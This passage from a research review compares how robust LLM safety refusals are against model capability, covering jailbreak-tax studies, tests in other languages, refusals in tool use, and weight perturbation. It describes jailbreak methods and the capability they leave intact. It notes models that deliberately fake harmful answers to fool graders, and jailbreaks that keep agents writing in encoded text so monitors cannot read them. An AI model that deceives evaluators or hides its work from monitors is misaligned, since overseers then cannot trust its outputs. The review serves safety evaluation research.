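Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong labels did little harm because the model already knew how to tell a good review from a bad one and largely ignored the examples. They call this "pseudo-robustness", and so they don't interpret the result as evidence that safety is fragile, although it looks like excellent evidence. A new pharmacist who sees a list that wrongly labels aspirin as an antibiotic will probably still treat it as a painkiller. If the same list gives the wrong meanings for the hospital's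 own shelf codes, she will fetch the wrong boxes because she has only the list to go on, not because her memory is worse for codes than for drugs.

The factor of 18 is also less reliable than it looks, because the figure for reviews is so close to zero that doubling it to 0.036, still a tiny effect, would halve the ratio. The safety task tests whether the model recognises unsafe text, which is a capability, and never requires it to refuse anything. Prior knowledge probably affects the safety task too, at least in larger models. The 3-billion-parameter version reportedly stayed above 70 percent accuracy on it with up to 60 percent of the labels wrong, whereas a model learning from mostly wrong labels should get most answers wrong. However, the paper elsewhere gives 50 percent as the highest share of wrong labels it tested.

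Familiarity with the attacked input also matters. McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision models, one with no training on attacked images, one with a little and one with a lot. They counted the steps a white-box attack needed to make each model misdescribe an image, first without a defensive instruction and then with the instruction repeated five times. With a large attack budget, the average rose from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for the untrained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The same defence gave much more protection where the attacked images were closer to what the model had seen in training, though repeating an instruction is a crude substitute for reasoning.

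In the OpenAI study, the sums were probably far more familiar to the models than the safety policies. Addition appears throughout their training data, much more often than a company's policy on how much detail about a crime is acceptable. A difference in robustness could therefore come from practice rather than from the subject matter. Testers could match the two tasks by inventing both. The prompt could define a made-up operation on numbers and, at similar length, a made-up rule about which requests to refuse. Testers would check that the model handles both equally well without an attack, then give the same attacker 25 attempts at each. They could also test each task without its definition, to make sure the model can't do it from memory.

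But a matched test would leave out part of what worries Soares and others, whose explanation is partly that models get more practice with skills than with values. A model could be equally robust on both invented tasks even if, once deployed, its refusals failed long before its arithmetic. Comparing familiar sums with real safety policies would show which fails first in practice, and the invented tasks would show whether the cause is safety itself or a lack of practice.

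## What capability remains when safety is broken

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal is only useful to an attacker if the answer is good, so several research groups have measured how well models perform while jailbroken. Their results bear on the asymmetry claim, which is that safety behaviour fails under perturbations that capability survives. If a jailbroken model answers as well as it normally does, the same input has broken its safety behaviour without reducing its capability.

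Early results pointed the other way. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and supposedly succeeded against GPT-4 43 percent of the time. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Earlier judges had often counted anything other than a refusal as a success, so Souly and colleagues built one that also scores quality:

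score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. An empty answer and a refusal therefore both score 0.

To measure how jailbreaks affect answer quality separately from refusals, one study tested 37 of them where a refusal was unlikely. It applied them to harmful requests sent to a model that its makers had trained to drop its safety behaviour, and to exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most.

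### Teaching a model to refuse sums

Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise that a language model acting as judge may lack. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked the models' answers against the known ones.

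They produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model in its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, not to answer questions about maths or biology. The second was to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. The third was to reword school maths problems to sound sinister, for example by replacing apples with bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse.

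The jailbreak tax compares two accuracies. Let B be the share of questions that the original model gets right before anyone makes it refuse. Let J be the share that the jailbroken model gets right, counting only the questions it answers. Then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 93.9 percent of the school maths problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 of 1,000 problems, 450 of them correctly. J is then 450 / 600, or 75 percent, and the tax is (93.9 − 75) / 93.9, or about 20 percent. The 400 refusals lower the jailbreak's success rate but don't affect the tax. In the terms of "Choosing a common unit", the tax is the share of the baseline lost.

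Nikolić and colleagues found that bypassing a model's refusals reduced its accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92 percent. Adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt did not reduce the 70B model's accuracy, and fine-tuning the refusals away reduced it only slightly, so the refusals themselves had not damaged the model's skills. A many-shot attack also had little effect on accuracy. But when a second language model kept rewriting the question until the 70B model answered, accuracy on school maths fell by 91 percent, to about 8 correct answers in every 100.

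The rewriting may have caused some of that loss by changing the problem rather than by reducing capability. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also ran versions in which they told the rewriting model to leave the core of the question alone. One of these still cut accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40 percent, so altered questions probably don't explain all of the loss.

The share of accuracy lost to a jailbreak didn't clearly rise with the difficulty of the task. The most damaging attack removed over 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and even more on school maths. The loss also didn't clearly depend on how often a jailbreak succeeded or on the size of the model, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

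Odd subject matter might confuse a model even without a jailbreak, so as a control the researchers wrote matching versions of the sinister maths problems about harmless oddities such as unicorns and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1 percent of the ordinary problems but only 52.0 percent of the unicorn versions. Because the rewording may have spoiled some problems, the team kept a sinister problem only if the model solved its harmless version. On the remaining problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy under jailbreaks, two of which got it to answer more than 99 percent of the time.

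Measuring the tax also requires a good baseline. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, report taxes as low as −41 percent on competition maths, which would mean that a jailbreak improved the model. They explain that the model fails to answer many of the hardest problems, so the ones it does answer are easier than average. That can't be the whole reason, because on the easiest level one jailbroken model got 79 percent of all the problems right, including those it didn't answer, compared with a baseline of 70. Nikolić and colleagues had measured a baseline of 90.1 percent for the same model at that level, which would make the tax about +10 percent instead of −16.

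### Stronger models lose less

The best evidence that capability survives jailbreaking comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. They tested five Claude models, and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum reasoning effort. The questions were harmless, so the researchers didn't need to train the models to refuse them first.

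Across all jailbreaks and benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7 percent, or 7.1 points. In the table, the benefit of reasoning is the average number of points that models gain, without a jailbreak, when they reason before answering.

| Benchmark | Benefit of reasoning | Haiku 4.5: normal | Jailbroken | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: normal | Jailbroken |
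|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 1.1 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | 6.8 | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 7.5 | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| DNA cloning | 17.2 | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.7 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

About two-thirds of Opus's average loss comes from the cloning questions. Without them, it would have lost 2.9 points, or 3.5 percent. The cloning benchmark also seems to have only 33 questions, each worth about 3 points, because every normal score on it is a multiple of 1/33.

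Across all models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on graduate-level science and 12.0 percent on biosecurity knowledge, where reasoning hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, though they didn't test this. The length of the jailbreaks may also explain the difference. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a cloning question but only about 1,300 to a biosecurity one, and jailbreaks that added more text generally did more damage. Five benchmarks are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

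Much of the weaker models' loss came from failing to read the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode it, and in a sample of transcripts from three models, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less while Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern. None of the 28 jailbreaks uses a second model to rewrite the question, the method that caused the largest loss in the earlier study, and even a model that decodes well can't recover information that a rewrite has removed.

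Guessing makes the measured loss of capability too small. The answer options appeared in plain text, so a model that couldn't decode a question could still guess the correct one. The usual correction for guessing among four options raises Haiku's loss on the biosecurity questions from 33 to 47 percent, but Opus's only from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. Refusals can make the loss look larger. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all the questions, so if a model refused a harmless question because its disguise looked suspicious, the refusal counted as lost capability.

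The evaluation also used ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak and kept the best score. It did the same for the normal scores, so the two are comparable. But any single strategy would have given jailbroken scores several points lower on most jailbreaks. Comparing robustness this way means searching for inputs that break safety, then searching for prompts that preserve capability.

All the models were from one family, and most of the jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block harmful ones. The strongest attack in the study usually does get past them, and under it Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy. However, getting past a classifier doesn't test whether the model itself would refuse, so it is no surprise that the model stays capable.

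### Longer tasks and deliberate mistakes

Multiple-choice questions may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's capability in real use. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6 percent without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40 percent, to about 35 percent, with individual reductions ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 percent.

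The 40 percent figure could be too high or too low. Some of the jailbreaks required the model to work entirely in encoded text so that a monitor couldn't read what it was doing, but the model kept reverting to plain text. Staying in encoded text might have reduced its accuracy further. A more skilled attacker might also have found a way to preserve more accuracy.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also show that some jailbreaks reduce a model's capability much more than others. They tested two on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one and 32.3 percent under the other, which isn't far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. They warn that such a large difference suggests attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce capability less.

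Results on harmless questions may not carry over to harmful ones, because a model might answer a harmful question badly on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that, of more than 80 models given harmful requests, many often chose to fake a harmful answer rather than refuse or comply, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. When the researchers told models to write such fakes, the answers fooled every judge they tried that used only the text.

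If a model deliberately gave a false recipe for a dangerous chemical, both its safety and capability scores would be wrong. A grader judging harm would record a safety failure, and a chemist checking the recipe would record a loss of capability, even though the model had withheld the dangerous information and still knew the chemistry.

### What attackers throw away

Suppose a forger tries fifty altered prescriptions for morphine. The pharmacist rejects most of them, and a few confuse her so badly that she hands over aspirin. The forger keeps the three that got him morphine. Anyone who saw only those three would conclude that forgeries overcome her caution but never impair her ability to read labels, because he threw away the ones that did both.

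Jailbreaks are selected in a similar way. Fifteen of the 28 in Zhu and colleagues' study came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which red-teamers were paid more the more answers they got to ten harmful questions. In the later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, an answer counted only if it scored at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would get, so a jailbreak that ruins the model's ability to do chemistry would not succeed under this rule.

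Researchers select for surviving capability as well. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) tested changes to models' internal activity that made them easier or harder to jailbreak. In its main experiments, it kept only changes that barely affected scores on a general knowledge exam. This is a sensible way to separate jailbreaking from general damage, but the results therefore can't be evidence that capability tends to survive. Attack developers now compete to preserve capability too. Lu and colleagues, for example, present a low jailbreak tax as one of their method's advantages.

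In tests by Souly and colleagues, the best single jailbreak against GPT-4o had an average score of 0.74 out of 1. An attacker who tried all the jailbreaks and kept the most useful answer to each request would have averaged 0.95.

Selection could make safety look more fragile than capability even when the reverse is true. For example, an attacker might test 1,000 disguises, of which 10 percent break safety and 50 percent ruin capability, independently. Capability fails five times as often as safety. The attacker would find 100 disguises that break safety, discard the 50 that also ruin the answers, and publish the other 50. In the published set, safety always fails and capability never does. Even if he published all 100, safety would always fail and capability would fail only half the time, because he chose the disguises for their effect on safety.

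Selection can't easily explain why losses fell from 33.1 to 7.7 percent in the Anthropic results, because Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same jailbreaks. Selected attacks are also the ones that matter in practice, since an attacker needs only one that works. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which is sound advice however people found the jailbreaks. But their results can't show that safety is more fragile than capability, because nobody searched as hard for inputs that break capability and leave safety intact.

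### Attacking both and measuring both

A crossed experiment would remove this bias. Testers would start with harmful requests the model reliably refuses and questions it reliably answers correctly. They would split each set in half and use the first half of each to search for attacks.

One attacker would run two searches, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. In the first, the attacker would keep the 20 disguises that overcome the most refusals, without checking whether the answers are useful. In the second, they would keep the 20 that cause the most wrong answers, without checking the effect on refusals. Testers would then apply all 40 disguises to the unused halves of both sets, because some will have done well in the searches by luck.

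The experiment gives four failure rates. The numbers in this table are invented, and show two results that it might produce.

| Attacks chosen to break | Result A: safety failures | Result A: capability failures | Result B: safety failures | Result B: capability failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Capability | 40% | 15% | 5% | 60% |

The first row is the same in both results and shows safety failing twelve times as often as capability. Studies of the jailbreak tax can provide data only for this row. Only the second row shows whether the difference comes from the model or from the choice of attacks.

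Result A supports the asymmetry claim. Safety fails more often under both sets of attacks, even those chosen to cause wrong answers, and the same effort breaks safety 60 percent of the time but capability only 15 percent. Result B doesn't support it, because each behaviour fails under the attacks chosen against it and survives the others. Averaging over the rows gives the same verdict:

gap = average safety failure rate − average capability failure rate

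In result A the gap is 50 − 10, or 40 points. In result B it is 32.5 − 32.5, or zero.

The result could also be mixed. If the second row were 5 and 15 percent, safety would be much easier to break on purpose but would hold up under attacks on capability. That would worry a company that expects attackers, but it would be weaker support for Soares, whose prediction didn't depend on anyone attacking the system. The safety failure rate under attacks chosen to break capability is the most informative number for his argument, because nobody would have chosen those attacks for their effect on safety. Testers could add a third row of disguises drawn at random to see what happens without selection.

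As in any fair comparison, testers would count nonsensical answers separately and pair each harmful request with a matching harmless one, disguised in the same way. They should also record refusals and answer quality separately, instead of multiplying them as Souly and colleagues do.

Published work covers three of the four numbers, but not for a single model with equal budgets. Studies of jailbreaks provide the first row, and the studies in "What happens when capability is attacked" provide capability failures under attacks on capability. More recently, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) used eight kinds of follow-up message, including doubt, insults and appeals to majority opinion, to pressure reasoning models into changing their answers to maths and multiple-choice questions.

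No published study appears to report the fourth number, the safety failure rate under attacks chosen to break capability. A first estimate would take little work. Researchers could reuse the follow-up messages by sending them after a refusal, but some, such as emotional appeals, resemble known jailbreaks and so aren't neutral. The irrelevant sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems would be a better choice, because the search that produced them rewarded only wrong answers. Testers could add these sentences to harmful requests and to matching harmless ones, and count how often the model switches between refusing and complying.

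## Changes that nobody chose in order to cause failure

Soares expected alignment to fail when AI systems moved into unfamiliar conditions, even if nobody attacked them. The closest tests of this available today use ordinary changes, such as a user writing in Turkish, a maths problem with different numbers, or a company connecting its chatbot to tools. If safety behaviour is inherently more fragile than capability, these changes should degrade refusals more than skills.

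Most of the evidence covers either capability or safety behaviour, but not both. Researchers have changed names and numbers mainly to test maths, and have moved models from chat to tool use mainly to test refusals. The best evidence on both in the same models comes from tests in different languages.

### Maths problems with new names and numbers

A templated benchmark turns one problem into many. One problem might be "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many does she have left?" A template replaces the name, the object and the three numbers with variables, adds the constraint that Ana can't give away more than she bought, and calculates the answer as boxes times pencils per box, minus pencils given away. A program can then produce as many versions as testers want, each with a known answer. The best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), has 100 templates, which *LPDS* (2026)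 describes as versions of 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

The loss is the accuracy on the original problems minus the average accuracy on the new versions. The program picks the values without using the model's answers, so the loss is an average rather than a worst case.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) puts the original loss from changed numbers at about 4 percent. It now looks premature to treat such losses as a sign that models weren't really reasoning, as the researchers who created the templates did. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant loss in only 8. Part of that loss may reflect difficulty rather than fragility, because the larger numbers in the new versions make the sums harder. Other versions add one or two steps of reasoning, according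 to *MathRobust-LV* (2025), and these steps also make the problems harder.

Recent models lose little accuracy on the basic versions. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning in ordinary language, lost 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 problems. It answered 1.8 percent of the problems correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so about half a percent must have gone from wrong to right.

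Combined changes lower accuracy more than single ones. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) used templates in several languages. Changing names lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and 4.7 for DeepSeek V3. Changing numbers and adding irrelevant details together lowered it by at least 6.5 points for every model except Gemini. These details came from a template, unlike the distracting sentences that Rajeev and colleagues searched for.

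Even these losses may overstate fragility. The original problems have been public for years, and a model trained on them starts from an inflated score. Published harmful requests could inflate refusal scores in the same way. Testers could check this by turning a harmful request into a template and varying the names, places and quantities. The templated benchmarks above contain only maths, so there is no refusal loss to compare with Haiku's loss of 1.3 points.

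### Refusals and maths in other languages

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on harmful requests and maths in English and 11 other languages. A language model translated the items, and each test used the same items in every language. The harmful requests contained no jailbreaks. The table gives the models' scores on 100 harmful requests and 100 competition maths problems in English and six of the other languages, with the change from English in brackets.

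| Language | Llama: refusals | Llama: maths | Qwen: refusals | Qwen: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| Arabic | 85.0% (−9.0) | 24.0% (−20.0) | 88.0% (−3.0) | 68.0% (−6.0) |
| Chinese | 87.0% (−7.0) | 36.4% (−7.6) | 92.0% (+1.0) | 70.7% (−3.3) |
| Hindi | 84.0% (−10.0) | 31.0% (−13.0) | 82.0% (−9.0) | 62.0% (−12.0) |
| Persian | 82.0% (−12.0) | 32.0% (−12.0) | 86.0% (−5.0) | 62.0% (−12.0) |
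| Russian | 87.0% (−7.0) | 38.4% (−5.6) | 88.0% (−3.0) | 71.7% (−2.3) |
| Turkish | 74.0% (−20.0) | 28.3% (−15.7) | 83.0% (−8.0) | 58.6% (−15.4) |

Across the six languages, Llama lost an average of 10.8 points on refusals and 12.3 on maths, while Qwen lost 4.5 and 8.5. Each test had only 100 items, so gaps of a few points in a single language could be chance, but the results show no sign that refusals drop sharply while maths scores hold steady.

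The choice of unit matters a lot for Llama, because it started at 94 percent on refusals and 44 percent on maths. Its failures to refuse became 2.8 times as common, while its maths errors became only 1.2 times as common. In log-odds, its refusal score fell about twice as much as its maths score. Qwen's two scores fell by nearly the same amount in log-odds, 0.46 for refusals and 0.41 for maths.

Qwen's result changes when we count refusals of safe prompts too. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested whether models can tell 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones. In English, Qwen refused 81.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and 6.4 percent of the safe ones, a gap of 75.1 points. In Persian it refused 76.6 and 22.9 percent, a gap of 53.7. Averaged over Persian, Hindi, Polish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese, the gap was about 14 points smaller than in English, while maths accuracy was about 8 points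 lower. Both were near 75 in English, so comparing the drops as percentages gives a similar result. Qwen's ability to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones fell more than its maths accuracy in five of the six languages, and a test of harmful requests alone would have missed most of this decline.

This is the best paired evidence for the asymmetry claim under an ordinary shift, but it comes from one small model, and translation errors may explain part of the result. A translator can lose a nuance that determines whether a borderline prompt is safe. A separate model classified 6.7 percent of the harmful prompts as benign after translation, but it also disagreed with the official labels on 11.3 percent of the English prompts, so its classifications can't establish how many translations were wrong. There may also be an error in the other direction. Al Sahili and colleagues capped the length of answers,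 and many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing, so the cap may have cut off some maths solutions before the final answer.

Studies of newer models cover only safety, and their results vary by company. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular sampling setting. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 configurations, representing far fewer separate models, were least safe in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which failed on 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which people checked the answers,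 found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English.

### Safe because the answer is useless

A model with poor Bengali may give no harmful help in that language because it can't give any help. This looks like caution, but it may disappear as the model's Bengali improves.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that open-ended safety tests in less common languages often confuse safety with basic failures of grammar. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models usually fail ordinary multilingual tasks by writing something incorrect, not by refusing. Small models are probably affected most. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 4.48 in English and averaged 2.67 in less common languages, while the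 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.80 and 4.01.

Al Sahili and colleagues found what looks like this effect when they used a fixed set of jailbreaks instead of plain requests. In Bengali, Llama's refusals rose by 27.8 points and Qwen's by 41.1. When the models didn't refuse, their answers were less harmful outside English, with average harm scores of 51 out of 100 for Llama and 55 for Qwen, compared with 73 for both in English. The researchers suggest that the models were worse at following long role-play instructions in other languages. The limit on answer length may also have cut off harmful details, so the lower harm scores may not be entirely due to incompetence. As with incoherent output, if a judge counts useless answers as safe, a model will get a better safety score for being bad at Bengali.

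Incomprehension may explain few of the safe answers that stronger models give. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check the Grok family's safe answers for incomprehension and found it in only 2.2 percent. After they corrected for it, the models' answers were still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the less common languages. Researchers could also detect incomprehension by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same language.

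The opposite mistake, counting refusals as failures of reasoning, can make capability look fragile. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 structural changes to the text of competition maths problems, including distorted syntax and visual encodings. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost an average of 53 and 47 percent of their accuracy, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, about as much as these much weaker models, but most of its loss came from refusals rather than bad reasoning.

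### From chat to tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Developers do much of their safety training on conversations, so agents are a natural place to look for the failure Soares predicted.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with a picture. Each model answered once without tools and once with four tools for examining the picture, such as zooming in or reading text. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often on all three benchmarks, by 5.7 points on average. The table gives the average failure rate for five of the models and for Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested separately because it has Google's own picture tools built in.

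| Model | Failures without tools | Failures with tools | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, built-in tools | 33.1% | 48.2% | 15.2 |

The tools' output seems to matter little, since models failed about equally often with a real zoom tool and with a fake one that returned the same picture (34.0 and 34.2 percent). Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets buried under the record of tool use. They point out that failures increased with the number of tool calls, but a model that decides to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools, so the refusals may explain the low number of calls. Better evidence is that repeating the request and picture just before the final answer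 reduced failures by 7.6 percent. In tests by Fu and colleagues, long documents weakened refusals of openly stated requests about as much as tools did here, but long conversations could have a different effect.

Open models tested without pictures show larger drops. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight models and moved from chat to tool use in stages. They first told the model that it was an agent, then gave it access to relevant tools, and finally ordered it to use those tools to carry out the request. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

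| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent | Tools available | Ordered to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The third column of figures is the most relevant to an ordinary shift, because an order to act adds pressure as well as changing the setting. In that column, refusals fell in all eight models, by between 6.4 and 38.9 points. Rodríguez and colleagues could still use the models' internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in both settings. This suggests that the models still represented the harm but that it led to refusal less often, much as the asymmetry claim predicts.

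*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that models had already refused in chat. When the models had tools and the prompt put no special pressure on them, between 10 and 52 percent of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. This measure is useful for a company that relies on chat tests, but it exaggerates the overall change because it counts only movement from safe to unsafe. The equivalent for Claude Haiku's maths would be to report the 1.8 percent of problems that went from right to wrong and leave out those that went from wrong to right.

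Across all the requests, three of the five models had lower failure rates with tools than in chat. Gemma 3 27B, for example, failed to refuse 36.7 percent of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on 17.2 percent. Llama-3.1-70B's failure rate was slightly higher with tools, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 24.7 to 54.4 percent. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a model with tools can write something harmful without making a forbidden call, but these figures don't show that tools made all five models less safe.

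A weak agent can look safe for the same reason as a model with poor Bengali. In the study, Command R 7B called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

None of these three studies measured how accurately the same models did ordinary tasks before and after they got tools. Takehi and colleagues cite research in which tools improve performance on visual tasks. If that holds for their 11 models, adding tools raised capability and lowered refusals, but they did not test usefulness. A suitable control would be to give models tools they don't need and ask them questions they can already answer. This would show whether merely having tools also makes their answers worse.

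### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents also vary when nothing changes at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton, ran 15 models five times on each task, with randomness turned down as far as the models allowed. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. For each task t, p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded, and T is the number of tasks:

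outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if an agent solves it five times out of five or fails it every time, but only 0.36 if the agent solves it four times out of five. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily.

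A model can pass a single first check by luck, so such variation inflates counts of requests that switched from a refusal in chat to an unsafe tool call. Average rates like those of Takehi and colleagues don't have this bias.

The Princeton researchers then introduced changes without looking for ones that caused failure. They reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and altered data formats, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For each kind of change,

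robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before, 1)

An agent that falls from 60 to 54 percent scores 0.9 because it lost a tenth of its baseline. Most models still did well when tools broke or formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered some models' scores more, particularly on GAIA. A misread instruction on τ-bench can lead to only a few possible actions, but on the open web it can start the wrong search.

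Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules during customer service, such as the rule against opening an account without verifying the customer's identity. The newest models broke fewer rules. The check doesn't test refusals, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is as much an arithmetic error as a safety failure. Still, the study comes close to a paired comparison. Its robustness scores cover only task accuracy, but the researchers could run the same rule check on the reworded tasks to see whether rewording causes rule violations more often than task failures.

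### Found by accident or found by searching

Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. A historian might innocently phrase a question this way, but this rewording became well known because people were looking for jailbreaks. They had tried many others, and those that didn't work attracted no attention.

Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests regardless of wording, and a researcher tries 40 rewordings on 100 requests each. By chance alone, the worst rewording will usually produce five or six failures instead of two. If the researcher reports only that rewording, the model appears to fail almost three times as often after a "natural" change, even though wording has no effect on it. Testing the same rewording on new requests would bring the figure back to about 2 percent. Past-tense phrasing has a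 real effect on some models, so that effect would also appear on new requests, but the phrasing would still be the most damaging of many rewordings rather than a typical one. A fair comparison would set it against the most damaging of equally many rewordings of a maths problem.

A test's name doesn't determine which kind of change it uses. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes an "attack" that changes the numbers in a problem but keeps the reasoning the same, as a template does. The attack would become a search if the program kept drawing numbers until the model failed. A change counts as found if the testers would have reported it whatever the result. They can ensure this by fixing the list of changes in advance, applying them all to both refusals and maths, and publishing every result.

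By that standard, the language results are mostly sound. Researchers first took an interest in less common languages partly because translation worked as a jailbreak, but Al Sahili and colleagues tested all their languages on both tasks and included those where little changed.

The move to tools has a different bias. Companies connect models to tools to do useful work, so they would probably never release a product in which capability had collapsed, but they might release one whose refusals had weakened if nobody tested for it. Even with no attacker involved, the changes that models encounter in real use have usually passed a capability test but may not have passed a safety test.

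## Disturbing the model's weights and activations

Most chat models that run on phones and laptops are compressed copies of a model that its developer evaluated at full size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable and assume it still refuses harmful requests.

Compression changes the model instead of the input, which removes one obstacle to comparing safety with capability. The same compressed model can take both a safety test and a capability test, so the damage is the same size for both. Changes to the input are harder to match, because nobody knows how to disguise an arithmetic problem exactly as heavily as a harmful request. The tests can still differ in difficulty, in starting score and in how testers mark the answers.

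A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it calculates from them while processing text. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, for example by rounding each 16-bit weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. Pruning deletes parts of the model. Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights or activations.

### Random noise

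Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations in every layer of a model:

A′ = A + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

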